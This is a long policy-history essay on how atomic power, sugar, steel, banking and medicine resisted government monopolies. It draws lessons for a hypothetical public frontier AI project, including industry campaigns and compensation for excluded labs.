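The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States and nearly every plant that could produce them. Almost any reactor that runs on uranium also makes some plutonium, so companies couldn't own power reactors either. The act revoked some private patents, with compensation. It also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered reactors as well as bombs. Anyone who disclosed this data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

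In the opening section of the 1946 act, Congress predicted that the law would need revision, and a later section set out a procedure for allowing civilian uses. When the commission judged that such a use had practical value, it had to send a report to the president, who would pass it to Congress. Once Congress had had the report for 90 days in session, the commission could license companies unless Congress had forbidden it. But these licenses generally couldn't cover a plant that produced fissionable material, so most power reactors would still have needed a new law.

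*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the government's nuclear safety regulator, notes that some of the most conservative members of Congress supported the monopoly despite having spent their careers fighting big government. They did so because of the bomb and the start of the Cold War. The main dispute in 1946 was whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy, and private ownership hardly came up.

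Private contractors nevertheless did most of the work. The commission kept the contracting system the Army had used to build the bomb, because hiring the scientists and engineers itself would have caused long delays. Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and Westinghouse later designed reactors for submarines. Contractors had to accept frequent inspections and couldn't subcontract without permission. Their engineers learned the technology, but the companies weren't allowed to use it for themselves. In 1946 and 1947, engineers from General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers worked together at Oak Ridge on what would have been the world's first power reactor, but the commission canceled it.

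An exclusive AI project that hired existing companies, as Forethought recommends, would train its future competitors in the same way. If the monopoly ended, those companies would be the best prepared to profit.

### The campaign for access

Utilities first asked for information, because without it they couldn't tell whether atomic power was worth having. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, supported them. In October 1947 he told business leaders in Detroit that atomic power was still far off, but announced that an industrial advisory group could look through the commission's secret work for commercial possibilities. James Parker, the president of Detroit Edison, led the group. After a year it recommended that the commission declassify more information and let its staff have more contact with industry. Mazuzan and Walker think the group had a more important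 effect on its own members, senior executives who now knew what the commission was doing.

Philip Sporn, who ran another power company, kept pressing Lilienthal for details about reactors. In August 1949 the commission let a committee under Sporn study its classified reactor research. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that same month, and weapons again took priority.

Lilienthal resigned in February 1950 and aired his frustration in *Collier's* magazine that June. He wrote that "no Soviet industrial monopoly" belonged more completely to the state than America's atomic industry, and he called for the repeal of the 1946 act. At about the same time, his friend Charles Thomas, of the chemical company Monsanto, proposed to the commission that Monsanto design, build and run reactors at its own expense to make both electricity and plutonium. Selling the plutonium to the government would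 offset the high cost of the electricity. The commission needed more plutonium after President Truman's decision in January to develop the hydrogen bomb. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical made a similar proposal that fall.

The commission responded in January 1951 with the Industrial Participation Program, which gave companies' technical staff security clearances and let them study the commission's reactor data. Each group then had to report whether it could design, build and operate a reactor. Two more groups joined, one led by Commonwealth Edison of Chicago and the other by Pacific Gas and Electric and the engineering firm Bechtel. The commission later accepted a proposal from Dow and Detroit Edison for $250,000 of further studies and development work, according to Physics Today's *Industrial Atomic Power* (1952).

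The first four reports from industry groups became public in May 1953. All four groups thought they could build a reactor that produced both electricity and plutonium, but none thought that any reactor built soon could pay for itself by selling electricity alone, according to AIP's *Industrial Atomic Power* (July 1953). By their own assessment, the companies that most wanted to enter the business would need the government as a customer. Some industry spokesmen disliked this plan because the government would eventually have enough plutonium, and any further purchases would then be a subsidy.

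### Congress takes up the question

The 1946 act had created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. In 1952 its staff produced a 400-page study of private atomic power. The study included an informal poll of executives, officials, scientists and lawyers, which found strong interest in opening the field. The following spring, supporters of atomic power founded the Atomic Industrial Forum, whose board included executives of large corporations. In June 1953 the committee began a month of public hearings, with more than 50 witnesses from 46 companies, agencies and other organizations. Most witnesses said private companies would still need government help.

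In May 1953 the commission had also proposed changing the law to let companies own reactors, buy or lease fissionable material, and keep more of their patent rights. But it admitted that atomic power wasn't yet practical enough for the report that the 1946 act required. Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, accused the commission of trying to get around that requirement and called the plan a "giveaway" that would mainly benefit the companies already holding government contracts. Gordon Dean, who had replaced Lilienthal as chairman, replied that companies would own only what they had paid for or made themselves.

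Holifield was right about the procedure, because Congress had written a test for opening the monopoly and the commission wanted to open it before atomic power passed that test. The founders of an AI project might write a similar test into its treaty, such as proof that outside training was safe. The atomic case suggests that a government that wanted to open the field sooner would change the test.

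Even the committee's chairman, Republican Sterling Cole, doubted that industry was ready. Shortly before the hearings, he told the House that nobody was willing to invest private money yet, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1953). He was more worried that the Soviet Union would build an atomic power plant while the United States still concentrated on weapons.

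### The fight over the 1954 act

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share material for peaceful uses. Two months later he asked Congress to open atomic power to private companies. Sterling Cole, chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, rejected the Atomic Energy Commission's draft legislation because it would have given the president too much power, so the committee wrote its own bill. The committee's counsel, George Norris Jr., who had long experience in industry, took the licensing rules almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs radio licenses.

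The final law gave companies the right to own reactors under license and much better access to technical information. Most companies also hoped to own their fuel, but the committee believed that Congress would never let a private company own enough material for a bomb. The government kept ownership and leased the fuel to reactor operators for another decade, until a 1964 law changed this (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*).

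| | Owner under the 1946 act | Owner under the 1954 act | Owner after the 1964 law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power reactors | Government | Companies or public utilities, with a license | Companies or public utilities, with a license |
| Enriched fuel | Government | Government, which leased it out | Companies could own it, and had to from mid-1973 |
| Enrichment plants | Government | Government | Government, which enriched customers' uranium for a fee from 1969 |
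| Weapons | Government | Government | Government |

The strongest opposition came from senators who supported government-owned electric utilities. The administration wanted the commission to buy electricity from Dixon-Yates, a private consortium that planned a coal-fired plant on the Mississippi. This would offset power that the commission would otherwise buy from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, and many Democrats saw it as an attempt to weaken the authority. They also argued that the atomic bill would give private companies a technology that taxpayers had paid to develop, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986).

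On July 21, 1954, the Senate voted 55 to 36 against an amendment by Clinton Anderson of New Mexico that would have blocked such contracts. Anderson, Albert Gore of Tennessee and Wayne Morse of Oregon kept the debate going around the clock in one of the longest filibusters the Senate had seen. *The Charlotte News* reported that the next day they won a 45-to-41 vote to let the federal government produce atomic power commercially.

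The other major dispute was over patents. The committee's draft would have dropped the special patent rules of 1946 without replacing them. Lewis Strauss, the commission's new chairman, argued that contractors could then use patents from government work to shut everyone else out. He and Eisenhower, both strong supporters of private enterprise, wanted the government to be able to make patent owners license their inventions to competitors for a few years. The House preferred ordinary patent rights. On August 13 the Senate rejected, 48 to 41, the version negotiators from both chambers had agreed on, according to Voteview's *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242*.

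The negotiators then settled on five years of compulsory licensing. Supporters of public power lost most of what they had won in July, because the commission could sell only the electricity that its research and production plants happened to generate. Public utilities and cooperatives got priority in buying it. Eisenhower signed the act on August 30.

If AI companies were accused of taking a public technology, they could fairly reply that private investors paid for most of today's frontier models. That reply would grow weaker the longer a publicly funded project ran. After ten years, companies asking to use the project's methods would be in much the same position as the utilities of 1954.

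### What companies did with their new rights

The commission tried hard to attract private money. In January 1955 it offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, subsidize some of their research, and lend them fuel free for seven years. The companies would pay to build the plants. By August, five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for reactors, two of them without government assistance. This was more than the commission had expected, but most utilities waited.

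Companies had good reasons to be cautious about investing in atomic power, as Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. Atomic plants would cost much more than coal plants, and engineers still had many technical questions to answer. Participants in a 1957 business symposium concluded that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade. When Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lewis Strauss predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", he did not reflect what the commission or the industry believed.

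Companies also worried about accidents. In 1953 the commission had said that reactor owners would bear the financial risk, as in other industries. But private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, and a commission study published in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactor manufacturers told Congress that they wouldn't go ahead without protection. Congress responded that September with the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million of government money on top of the private insurance. The act also capped the total that victims could recover from everyone responsible at $560 million, which left the public to bear most of the cost of a very large accident.

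Labs that won back the right to train frontier models might want similar protection from liability, especially if the government had spent years warning that such training could be catastrophic. A liability cap would be hard to defend to voters, but insurers might not cover the labs without one.

The slow start also revived the case for public ownership. In 1956 Gore and Holifield proposed that the commission build six power reactors of different designs, and Congress narrowly rejected the bill. The country's first full-scale atomic power plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, was mostly a government project. The government owned the reactor, which Westinghouse designed, and the local utility supplied the site and the turbines. No American utility chose an atomic plant on cost alone, without government assistance, until December 1963.

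### Did industry reverse the monopoly?

Mazuzan and Walker describe how the monopoly gradually opened between 1946 and 1954, as the commission considered civilian uses while developing reactors for the military, and companies pressed to take part directly. Neither effort could have succeeded alone, since companies had little to ask for until the government had working reactors, and the commission needed evidence that someone would use the technology.

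Industry's requests don't explain why the law changed in 1954 and not in 1950. By 1954, an experimental reactor in Idaho had produced a little electricity (in December 1951), the Navy had tested a submarine reactor (in 1953), and the government had more uranium. A Republican administration that wanted private companies to do as much as possible had also taken office. Commission staff had first drafted a plan for the government to develop atomic energy with private assistance, but Eisenhower's advisers wanted companies to develop it with government assistance. Eisenhower was "sensitive to growing business pressure", according to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, so some of industry's influence may have worked through him.

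Walker and Wellock emphasize foreign competition most. Forecasts didn't suggest that the United States would need atomic power soon, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would side with the Soviet Union if it won. In his 1957 speech, Attorney General Brownell also listed other countries' commercial plans among the reasons for ending the monopoly (Department of Justice, 1957).

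The utilities' caution after 1954 supports this explanation, but less strongly than it first seems. Reactor manufacturers had more to gain than the utilities that would have to buy reactors, and the manufacturers expected to sell abroad, where many countries needed new power sources sooner. A utility might also have wanted the right to build a reactor years before it planned to build one. Industry probably helped shape the new law and made it easier to pass, but without the Cold War the change would likely have come later.

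The race argument also didn't favor private companies as clearly as they suggested. Holifield agreed that the United States must not "take second place", but concluded that the government should build more reactors itself. The Soviet government connected a small atomic power plant to its grid in June 1954, and the British government opened a much larger one in 1956. Fear of losing the race persuaded nearly everyone in Washington to hurry, but the choice of private industry came mostly from the economic views of Eisenhower's party. AI companies that warned about China could face the same problem, because a government might respond by giving its own project more money.

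### Civilian reactors and military weapons

Congress opened atomic power to industry but kept atomic weapons under a government monopoly that continues today. It could separate the two because power companies sell electricity, which nobody can turn into a bomb. The dangerous part is the fuel, which officials could measure, lease to licensed companies and take back.

The separation between civilian and military uses of atomic energy was never complete. Monsanto and the other early applicants had planned to use the same reactors to make electricity and plutonium for weapons, and Holifield complained that private ownership would put companies in the business of making bombs. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. But Congress considered licensing and inspection good enough to allow a private industry in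 the United States.

Frontier AI may not have a comparable dividing line. The same model can fix a company's software and find ways to attack someone else's, and anyone who leased its weights could copy them. The closest equivalent to leasing fuel would be for the project to keep the weights and sell companies access to the model, but this wouldn't restore their right to train. If governments allowed outside training, they would probably start with large models for narrow tasks such as weather forecasting. Most excluded firms, though, would want to train general-purpose models, which make far more money and are much harder to limit to civilian use.

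## Public campaigns by industries facing nationalization

PanAmSat and the electric utilities mostly had to persuade officials, because few voters cared who owned satellites or reactors. Banks, sugar refiners and doctors dealt with the public every day, and when governments threatened their businesses after the Second World War, they appealed to voters. British steel companies did the same, though they had less direct contact with the public. All four industries gained at least some time. It is harder to tell how much the campaigns helped, because the British and Australian governments were also losing support over rationing and economic controls.

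### The four threats

In April 1949 Britain's governing Labour Party proposed to nationalize all sugar refining. Tate & Lyle refined about 53% of the country's sugar, according to *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1953), a Court of Appeal tax case about the cost of the company's campaign against nationalization. Tate & Lyle had hired a public relations firm, Aims of Industry, a few weeks before the proposal. In July the company introduced Mr Cube, a cartoon sugar lump with a sword and shield.

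Labour committed to nationalizing steel before it won office in 1945 and passed the law in November 1949. Steel companies campaigned against public ownership then and again in the late 1950s, when Labour threatened to renationalize them.

In August 1947, Australian Prime Minister Ben Chifley announced in a one-sentence press release that his Labor government would nationalize the private banks. He had held no public inquiry or talks with the industry, as Mills (2025) notes in *Ben Chifley versus the banks*, a review of a new history by Bob Crawshaw. Within days, eight of the banks' general managers met and decided to fight the plan.

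American doctors faced a milder proposal from President Truman, who wanted tax-funded health insurance for everyone but would have left hospitals private. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represented two-thirds of doctors, charged each member $25 to fight the plan, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Do You Really Want Socialized Medicine?* (2012).

| | Tate & Lyle | Steel companies | Australian banks | AMA |
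| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | £15,339 specifically against nationalization by October 1, 1949 | £556,000 before the 1959 election | Probably millions of pounds | About $4.5 million, plus $19 million from allies |
| Message | "Tate not State" | Free enterprise | Freedom against socialism | "The Voluntary Way is the American Way" |
| Messengers | Mr Cube, grocers, refinery workers | Company chairmen | Bank staff | Doctors |
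| Courts and elections | 1950 and 1951 elections | 1950, 1951 and 1959 elections | Constitutional case, then the 1949 election | 1950 and 1952 elections |
| Result | Labour never took over the company | Nationalized in 1951, mostly sold back, nationalized again in 1967 | Courts struck down the law and Labor lost office | Congress never voted on the plan |

### Who spoke for the industry

Owners rarely spoke only for themselves. Tate & Lyle's shareholders resolved in September 1949 that nationalization would bring "nothing but harm to workers, consumers and stockholders alike". But in the House of Lords' *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1954), Lord Morton found that the campaign had only one purpose, to stop the government from seizing the company's business and assets. That finding helped the company, because it could then deduct the cost of the campaign from its taxable profits. (American tax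 law doesn't let companies deduct the cost of campaigns like this.)

Time's *Tate v. State* credits Tate & Lyle's cartoon character, Mr Cube, to Roy Hudson, a former newspaperman and psychological warfare expert. According to Memories of the '60's' *Mr Cube* (2022), the company's campaign strategist later recalled advice that a popular cartoon character could get away with outrageous statements while the directors stayed dignified. PanAmSat later used a cartoon dog in a similar way. Mr Cube was also cheap to distribute because he appeared on the company's sugar cartons, which sold at a rate of two million a day. Time reported that some members of Parliament objected to political slogans on rationed food, but the Ministry of Food said it had no power to intervene.

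The Australian banks had 20,000 employees in 2,500 branches, and 1.5 million customers. Staff worked as political activists in the evenings and on weekends. The banks also wrote to their customers and shareholders, according to Allens, the law firm that represented them. They divided the message by city, with the Sydney banks talking about the constitution and totalitarianism and the Melbourne banks about jobs, families and farmers. The Sydney banks hid much of their role. *The mobilisation of capital behind 'the Battle for Freedom'* (Eather and Cottle, 2012) describes how they founded or funded front organizations to oppose Labor in public.

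The AMA had the best messengers in its doctors. Its publicists, Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter, sent them pamphlets to give their patients and resolutions for local clubs to pass and forward to Congress. More than 65,000 posters of *The Doctor*, a painting of a physician watching over a sick child, went up in medical offices and elsewhere, according to Time's *Expensive Operation*. Whitaker and Baxter also urged patients to buy private insurance as an alternative to Truman's plan. Insurers, drug companies and even clothing firms ran advertisements alongside the AMA's.

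Steel companies had no packets on which to print slogans and no branches in every town. Some bought newspaper space for their chairmen's statements, which the World Socialist Movement's *Who cares about steel nationalisation?* called tedious. British law barred political advertising from television, and the broadcasting authority told the government in 1958 that it would refuse any advertisements that broke the rules (Hansard 1958). The Conservative Party tried to offer a better messenger in a film starring a "no-nonsense" steelworker called Bill Jones, according to the BFI's *Steel Men Talking No.1 and No.2*.

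Steel was the only one of the four industries that a government took over. Weak messengers may have contributed, but Labour had also promised to nationalize steel in 1945, when it won a large majority. Labour didn't propose to nationalize sugar until 1949, and it lost most of its majority in the February 1950 election before it had passed a law nationalizing the industry.

### Lasting until an election

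The Conservative majority in the House of Lords amended the steel bill to postpone the takeover until after the next election. The Ashburton Guardian's *Fate of Steel Bill* (1949) explained that this would let a Conservative government scrap the law before it took effect. Labour narrowly won the election in February 1950, and a state corporation took over the industry a year later. The Conservatives returned to power in October 1951 and sold most of the companies back to private owners. Another Labour government nationalized the industry again in 1967, ending the long reprieve that the steel companies' political allies had won them.

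The Australian banks used the courts to gain time. In August 1948 the High Court ruled that the bank nationalization law violated the constitution's guarantee of free trade among the states, and in 1949 the government lost its appeal to the Privy Council in London. According to Crawshaw (2016), the banks kept campaigning after they had won in court because they wanted to end the threat of nationalization permanently.

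By then the dispute had spread well beyond banking. Victoria's upper house blocked the state's budget in 1947, partly over bank nationalization, and forced an election that Labor lost badly. The chamber's president was also vice-chairman of the National Bank. In 1948 voters in every state rejected a federal proposal to control prices and rents. Chifley's government fell in December 1949, and Labor stayed out of federal office for 23 years.

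Truman's plan never reached a vote in Congress. The Republican Party adopted the AMA's position in its 1952 platform, and Whitaker and Baxter then raised money from doctors for Eisenhower's presidential campaign. Congress created public insurance for older Americans in 1965, despite the AMA's opposition, but most working-age people kept private coverage.

### Did the campaigns change minds?

The best evidence concerns the American Medical Association's campaign against national health insurance. In *Why Doesn't the United States Have National Health Insurance?*, Alsan and Neberai (2024) used the publicists' invoices and shipping records to measure how heavily the campaign covered each area, then compared changes in opinion between areas with more and less exposure. Before the campaign, nearly 70% of the people Gallup asked about the plan supported it. A one-standard-deviation increase in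 exposure, or one extra pamphlet or advertisement for every ten people, lowered support by about six percentage points and accounted for about a fifth of the growth in private health insurance over the next five years.

The pamphlets raised insurance enrollment most where more of the local doctors belonged to the American Medical Association, so the doctors themselves seem to have added to their effect. The campaign had no measurable effect on whether people had heard of the legislation, so it probably worked by changing what they associated with the bill.

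The study cannot easily rule out that opinion was already shifting before the campaign, because only two earlier polls covered the administration's plan. Gallup also later changed its wording toward the AMA's preferred terms. The study found no convincing effect on the Republican share of the vote. Republican legislators from areas heavily exposed to the campaign were more likely to oppose the plan, but Truman might have failed to get it past conservatives in his own party anyway.

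Historians disagree about how effective the Mr Cube campaign was. David Kynaston calls it "astonishingly effective" in a passage quoted in *Tate & Lyle's Mr. Cube* (2013), and the political theorist Ralph Miliband blamed business propaganda for Labour's defeat. Crowcroft and Theakston (2013), in *The fall of the Attlee Government, 1951*, find no single explanation convincing. They emphasize food shortages, exhausted ministers and a redrawing of constituencies that accounted for a quarter to a half of Labour's losses in 1950. The Conservatives had led most opinion polls since 1947. In October 1948, nine months before Mr Cube appeared, a Gallup poll reported in *Opinion Poll in Britain* found that nationalization was the least popular thing the government had done.

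The Mr Cube campaign therefore can't have created the public's dislike of nationalization, but it may have linked that dislike to sugar. Even that effect is uncertain. At Labour's conference in October 1950, ministers indicated that they had dropped plans for more nationalization, although one of them, Herbert Morrison, said the government was still interested in sugar and cement, according to NZPA's *Plans Not Dropped*. The 1951 manifesto didn't mention sugar, but a government with a majority of six had good reason to avoid that fight even without the campaign.

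Bank nationalization probably hurt Chifley more than sugar nationalization hurt the British government. It was the dominant theme of the 1949 election, according to the Museum of Australian Democracy. But Honest History's *Ben Chifley's botched attempt to nationalise Australia's banks* (2017) also attributes his defeat to petrol rationing, leftover wartime controls, and his failure to run a campaign of his own. The banks were defending a service their customers used, and the government had barely explained why it wanted to abolish private banking.

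The steel campaign before the 1959 British election was expensive and seems to have achieved little by itself. An Oxford study summarized in Commercial Motor's *Post-Mortem* (1960) estimated that industry spent £1,435,000 on politically relevant publicity. Steel interests spent £556,000 of that, and a huge opinion poll cost another £475,000. That summer only 6% of people had named nationalization as a major issue. After Labour lost, 20% called it one of the main causes of the defeat, but the questions were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Another survey found that people opposed further nationalization by nearly seven to one, although a substantial majority thought it had worked for electricity and airlines. People seem to have judged public ownership mostly by their own experience of it.

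### What AI companies could copy

Excluded AI firms could easily afford a campaign like the AMA's. Alsan and Neberai calculate that the $19 million the AMA's allies spent on advertising would be about $240 million today, which would bring the cost of the whole campaign to roughly $300 million. That is almost four times what AI committees spent on congressional races in 2026.

AI firms could also reach people through their own products, as Tate & Lyle did. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). A company could show all its users a warning about a proposed ban, with a button for contacting Congress.

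Other technology companies have used their own apps to campaign against government restrictions, with mixed results. In 2015 Uber added a feature to its New York app that showed how long passengers might wait if the city limited the number of its cars. The city dropped the plan within a week but imposed a limit in 2018. In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to call Congress about the bill to force its sale. They flooded offices with calls, and a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. The calls seemed to confirm legislators' fear that TikTok had too much influence. A chatbot that lobbied its users would probably cause an even stronger reaction, especially if it did so while helping them with something else.

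Companies would also find it harder to present a training ban as a personal threat. Chifley's plan would have closed people's own banks. Under a training ban, chatbot users could keep the models they already had, and the project might eventually offer them better ones. Companies could warn about higher prices and less choice later, but users would have to take those warnings on trust.

In the Pew survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become more negative about AI after two years of improving attitudes, and that young adults' views had changed most. AI companies would therefore need others to speak for them, such as small businesses or hospitals that relied on their models. The companies couldn't count on experts to take one side, as the AMA largely could, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio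 both endorsed SB 1047.

Distrust of government would help the companies more. Pew found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that, with a Republican in the White House, this doubt is now more common among Democrats than Republicans. The closest modern equivalent of "Tate not State" is the argument that no president should control the only frontier lab. Whichever party is out of power might be receptive to it, and it would probably work better than a defense of the companies.

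Many people who distrust the government still want it to do more about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate the technology. Gallup's 2025 survey found majority support for independent testing and for countries working together to develop AI. Companies could argue that supporting cooperation doesn't require supporting a monopoly. They could offer strict outside testing of private labs as an alternative, as the AMA did with private insurance. Tate & Lyle was attacking a policy that voters already disliked, but AI companies that opposed all limits would be taking an unpopular position.

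The companies would also face better-prepared opponents. Truman's officials planned a publicity campaign but never ran it, partly because they worried about the rules on lobbying by the executive branch. Supporters of AI safeguards already have well-funded super PACs, which had outspent the industry's by June 2026.

Delay would be worth more to an AI lab than it was to a steelmaker, since two years could cover several generations of models. American elections come every two years, so opponents of a project would rarely wait long for another chance to stop it. But the steel companies and the Australian banks each had a major party that had promised to reverse the policy. AI companies have allies and critics in both American parties, so delaying a project until an election might not be enough unless one party commits to ending it.

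## Compensation and equity as ways to reduce opposition

The founders of a project could try to pay companies not to fight it. American courts would probably award companies little or nothing for a training ban, so the size of any payment would depend mostly on bargaining.

### When a company would accept

Suppose a company would be worth V more if it stayed in frontier development than if the ban held. It has a chance p of defeating the ban, and fighting would cost c. A company that cares only about money should accept an offer S when

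S ≥ pV − c.

In return it would drop its lawsuits, stop campaigning and give up frontier training, even if someone else later overturned the ban.

The numbers below are invented. The leading lab is the one from the takings example, and a ban would cost it $130 billion. The venture fund owns 2% of that lab and bears 2% of what the lab spends fighting the ban.

| | V | p | c | Lowest acceptable offer |
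| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading lab | $130 billion | 20% | $1 billion | $25 billion |
| Small developer | $500 million | 2% | $15 million | Nothing |
| Venture fund | $2.6 billion | 20% | $20 million | $500 million |

The small developer would spend $15 million for an expected gain of $10 million, so it wouldn't fight alone. But a successful campaign helps every excluded firm, including those that didn't fund it. While the leading lab is fighting, the small developer has a 20% chance of getting its business back without spending anything, and it should want at least $100 million to give that up. Once the lab settles, most of that chance disappears, so founders should settle with their strongest opponents first.

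But labs could hold out for a higher price. The last lab left unsigned would have private frontier AI to itself if it beat the ban, so V might rise to $300 billion. Even if losing its allies cut its chance of winning to 15%, its price would rise from $25 billion to $44 billion, so every lab would want to sign last. Founders could make each offer conditional on the other labs accepting, or reward early signers. Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a proposal for a lab run jointly by states and companies, promises temporary economic and decision-making advantages to the first seven labs and states that join.

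Rising valuations can also make an offer obsolete. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in September 2025, according to Anthropic (2025), and nearly $2.2 trillion on December 3, 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). If a ban would destroy 65% of that value, as in the takings example, and the company had a 20% chance of stopping it, its lowest price would have risen from about $24 billion to $286 billion in 15 months. (The true increase would be smaller, because some of the new value is cash from investors, which a ban wouldn't touch.)

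### What governments have paid before

In the 1930s the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) sold cheap electricity in competition with private utilities. Wendell Willkie ran Commonwealth & Southern, which owned most of the utilities in the valley. He fought the agency in court but had a standing offer to sell the government his whole company, according to Time's *Brutal Doctrine*. Eighteen utilities won an injunction in December 1936 that held up the TVA's work until they lost at trial in 1938, according to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*.

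Willkie wanted $90 million for one subsidiary, Tennessee Electric Power, and the TVA's David Lilienthal offered $57 million. In January 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that the utilities had no right to protection from the agency's competition. A month later the two men agreed on $78.4 million, according to Financial History (2022).

That price is surprisingly high, because Willkie got nearly two-thirds of the difference between the two earlier figures even though his chance of winning in court had fallen almost to zero. The condition gives only the lowest price a company should accept, and a buyer may pay more for something it needs. The TVA needed power lines and customers that it could otherwise have acquired only slowly.

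Most of the money went to holders of Tennessee Electric's bonds and preferred stock, who were repaid in full. That left about $8 million for Willkie's company, Commonwealth & Southern, according to Time's *Appomattox Court House*. If an AI lab were compensated but still had to honor its computing contracts, most of the payment might similarly go to cloud companies. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's October IPO filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

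When Britain took over its coal mines on January 1, 1947, it had less need to bargain because the law compelled owners to sell. Arbitrators set a single total of £164.66 million for the main coal assets, according to Hansard (1950). Local boards valued the rest separately. An owner could argue about its share of the main sum but couldn't raise the total by holding out. Compensation eventually came to £388 million, mostly in government stock, according to Hansard (1973).

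The owners waited a long time for compensation. By March 1948 they had received only about £430,000, though the government also paid them interest while they waited (Hansard, 1953). The first large issue of stock, in June 1950, paid 3.5% a year and ran until at least 1977. British prices rose about fivefold in that time, so anyone who kept the stock lost most of its real value. An AI lab's investors would probably demand better protection.

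To set up the National Health Service in 1948, Britain's health minister, Aneurin Bevan, needed doctors' cooperation as well as property, but doctors voted almost nine to one against joining. Bevan offered them money and other concessions, and reportedly said that he had "stuffed their mouths with gold". He let consultants, the senior hospital specialists, keep their private patients and treat some of them in public hospitals. A full-time consultant earned up to £2,750 a year, and about a third of consultants also received merit awards of £500 to £2,500. The government set aside £66 million to compensate family doctors, who could no longer sell their practices.

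Before Britain's National Health Service opened in 1948, the Labour government offered consultants, the senior hospital doctors, high pay and the right to keep some private practice. These terms helped divide the medical profession, and the service opened on time that July. A frontier AI project could also offer senior researchers high pay and freedom to do some outside work. But such privileges are hard to take back. In the 1970s, a later Labour government fought the consultants over removing private beds from public hospitals.

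In 2022, Britain paid China General Nuclear (CGN) about £100 million for its 20% stake in the planned Sizewell C nuclear plant. The price covered the value of CGN's shares, its contribution to the project's development and a commercial return on its work, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero*. The payment was part of a £679 million investment that made the government a half owner. At the time, the partners expected the plant to cost about £20 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *UK government takes 50% stake, confirms backing for Sizewell C*.

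Removing CGN cost little because construction hadn't started and the payment seems to have reflected mainly what CGN had already invested. The same approach would produce a tiny offer to an AI lab. Mowshowitz calculates that before its share sale Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so repaying its net spending would cost about $10 billion. Investors who have since bought shares at a price that valued the company above $1 trillion would not accept that voluntarily.

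### Forms of payment

Money is only one of the things a project could offer.

| Form | Main cost to the project or its members | Whom it suits | Influence it gives recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | The whole sum at once | Shareholders, lenders and funds that must soon repay their own investors | None, but they could spend it on politics or a rival abroad |
| Government bonds | Interest, then repayment decades later | Pension funds and other patient investors | None |
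| Project shares without votes | Part of future profits | Investors who expect the project to succeed | A reason to lobby for higher prices and a longer monopoly |
| Revenue share | Part of sales, even in years without a profit | Labs that contribute their methods | A reason to press for faster releases |
| Guaranteed model access | Computing capacity and any discount | Start-ups and small developers | Little |
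| Supply contracts | Prices that may exceed those from open bidding | Cloud companies, chipmakers and absorbed labs | A great deal, if the project can't replace them |
| Jobs | Salaries close to what the labs pay | Researchers and engineers | Daily influence over technical decisions, and the threat to quit |

Equity and revenue shares look cheap because the project pays only if it earns money. But they also give companies a financial reason to oppose delays, which is a problem for a project whose main purpose is to be able to slow down. Congress accepted a similar conflict when it sold half of Comsat's founding shares to telephone carriers.

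Forethought's plan would set aside 23% of the project's shares to sell to companies and to countries that join later. Giving companies all of these shares as compensation would leave none to sell, and they would be worth $450 billion only if the project were worth almost $2 trillion. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would instead pay labs a share of revenue, backed by long-term purchase agreements, and give them permanent access to the new lab's models. That might suit a lab that mostly sells products, but it would do less for one whose investors are betting on its own future models.

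Jobs may matter most to the project's success. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, argues that many of the most important researchers are already so rich that they care more about the mission or the work than about another million dollars. Paying shareholders wouldn't make these people stay, and the project can't force them to try hard. jhallard adds that automating research could eventually weaken their position.

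Other incentives might cost less. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list patriotism, help with security, extra computing power and less bureaucracy as reasons a company might join a US government project, alongside payment and legal duties. They leave open which of these would work.

### The size of the bill

OpenAI most recently sought a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright would therefore cost about $3.45 trillion, excluding Google, Meta and all other developers. By comparison, the US government's entire research and development portfolio is about $200 billion.

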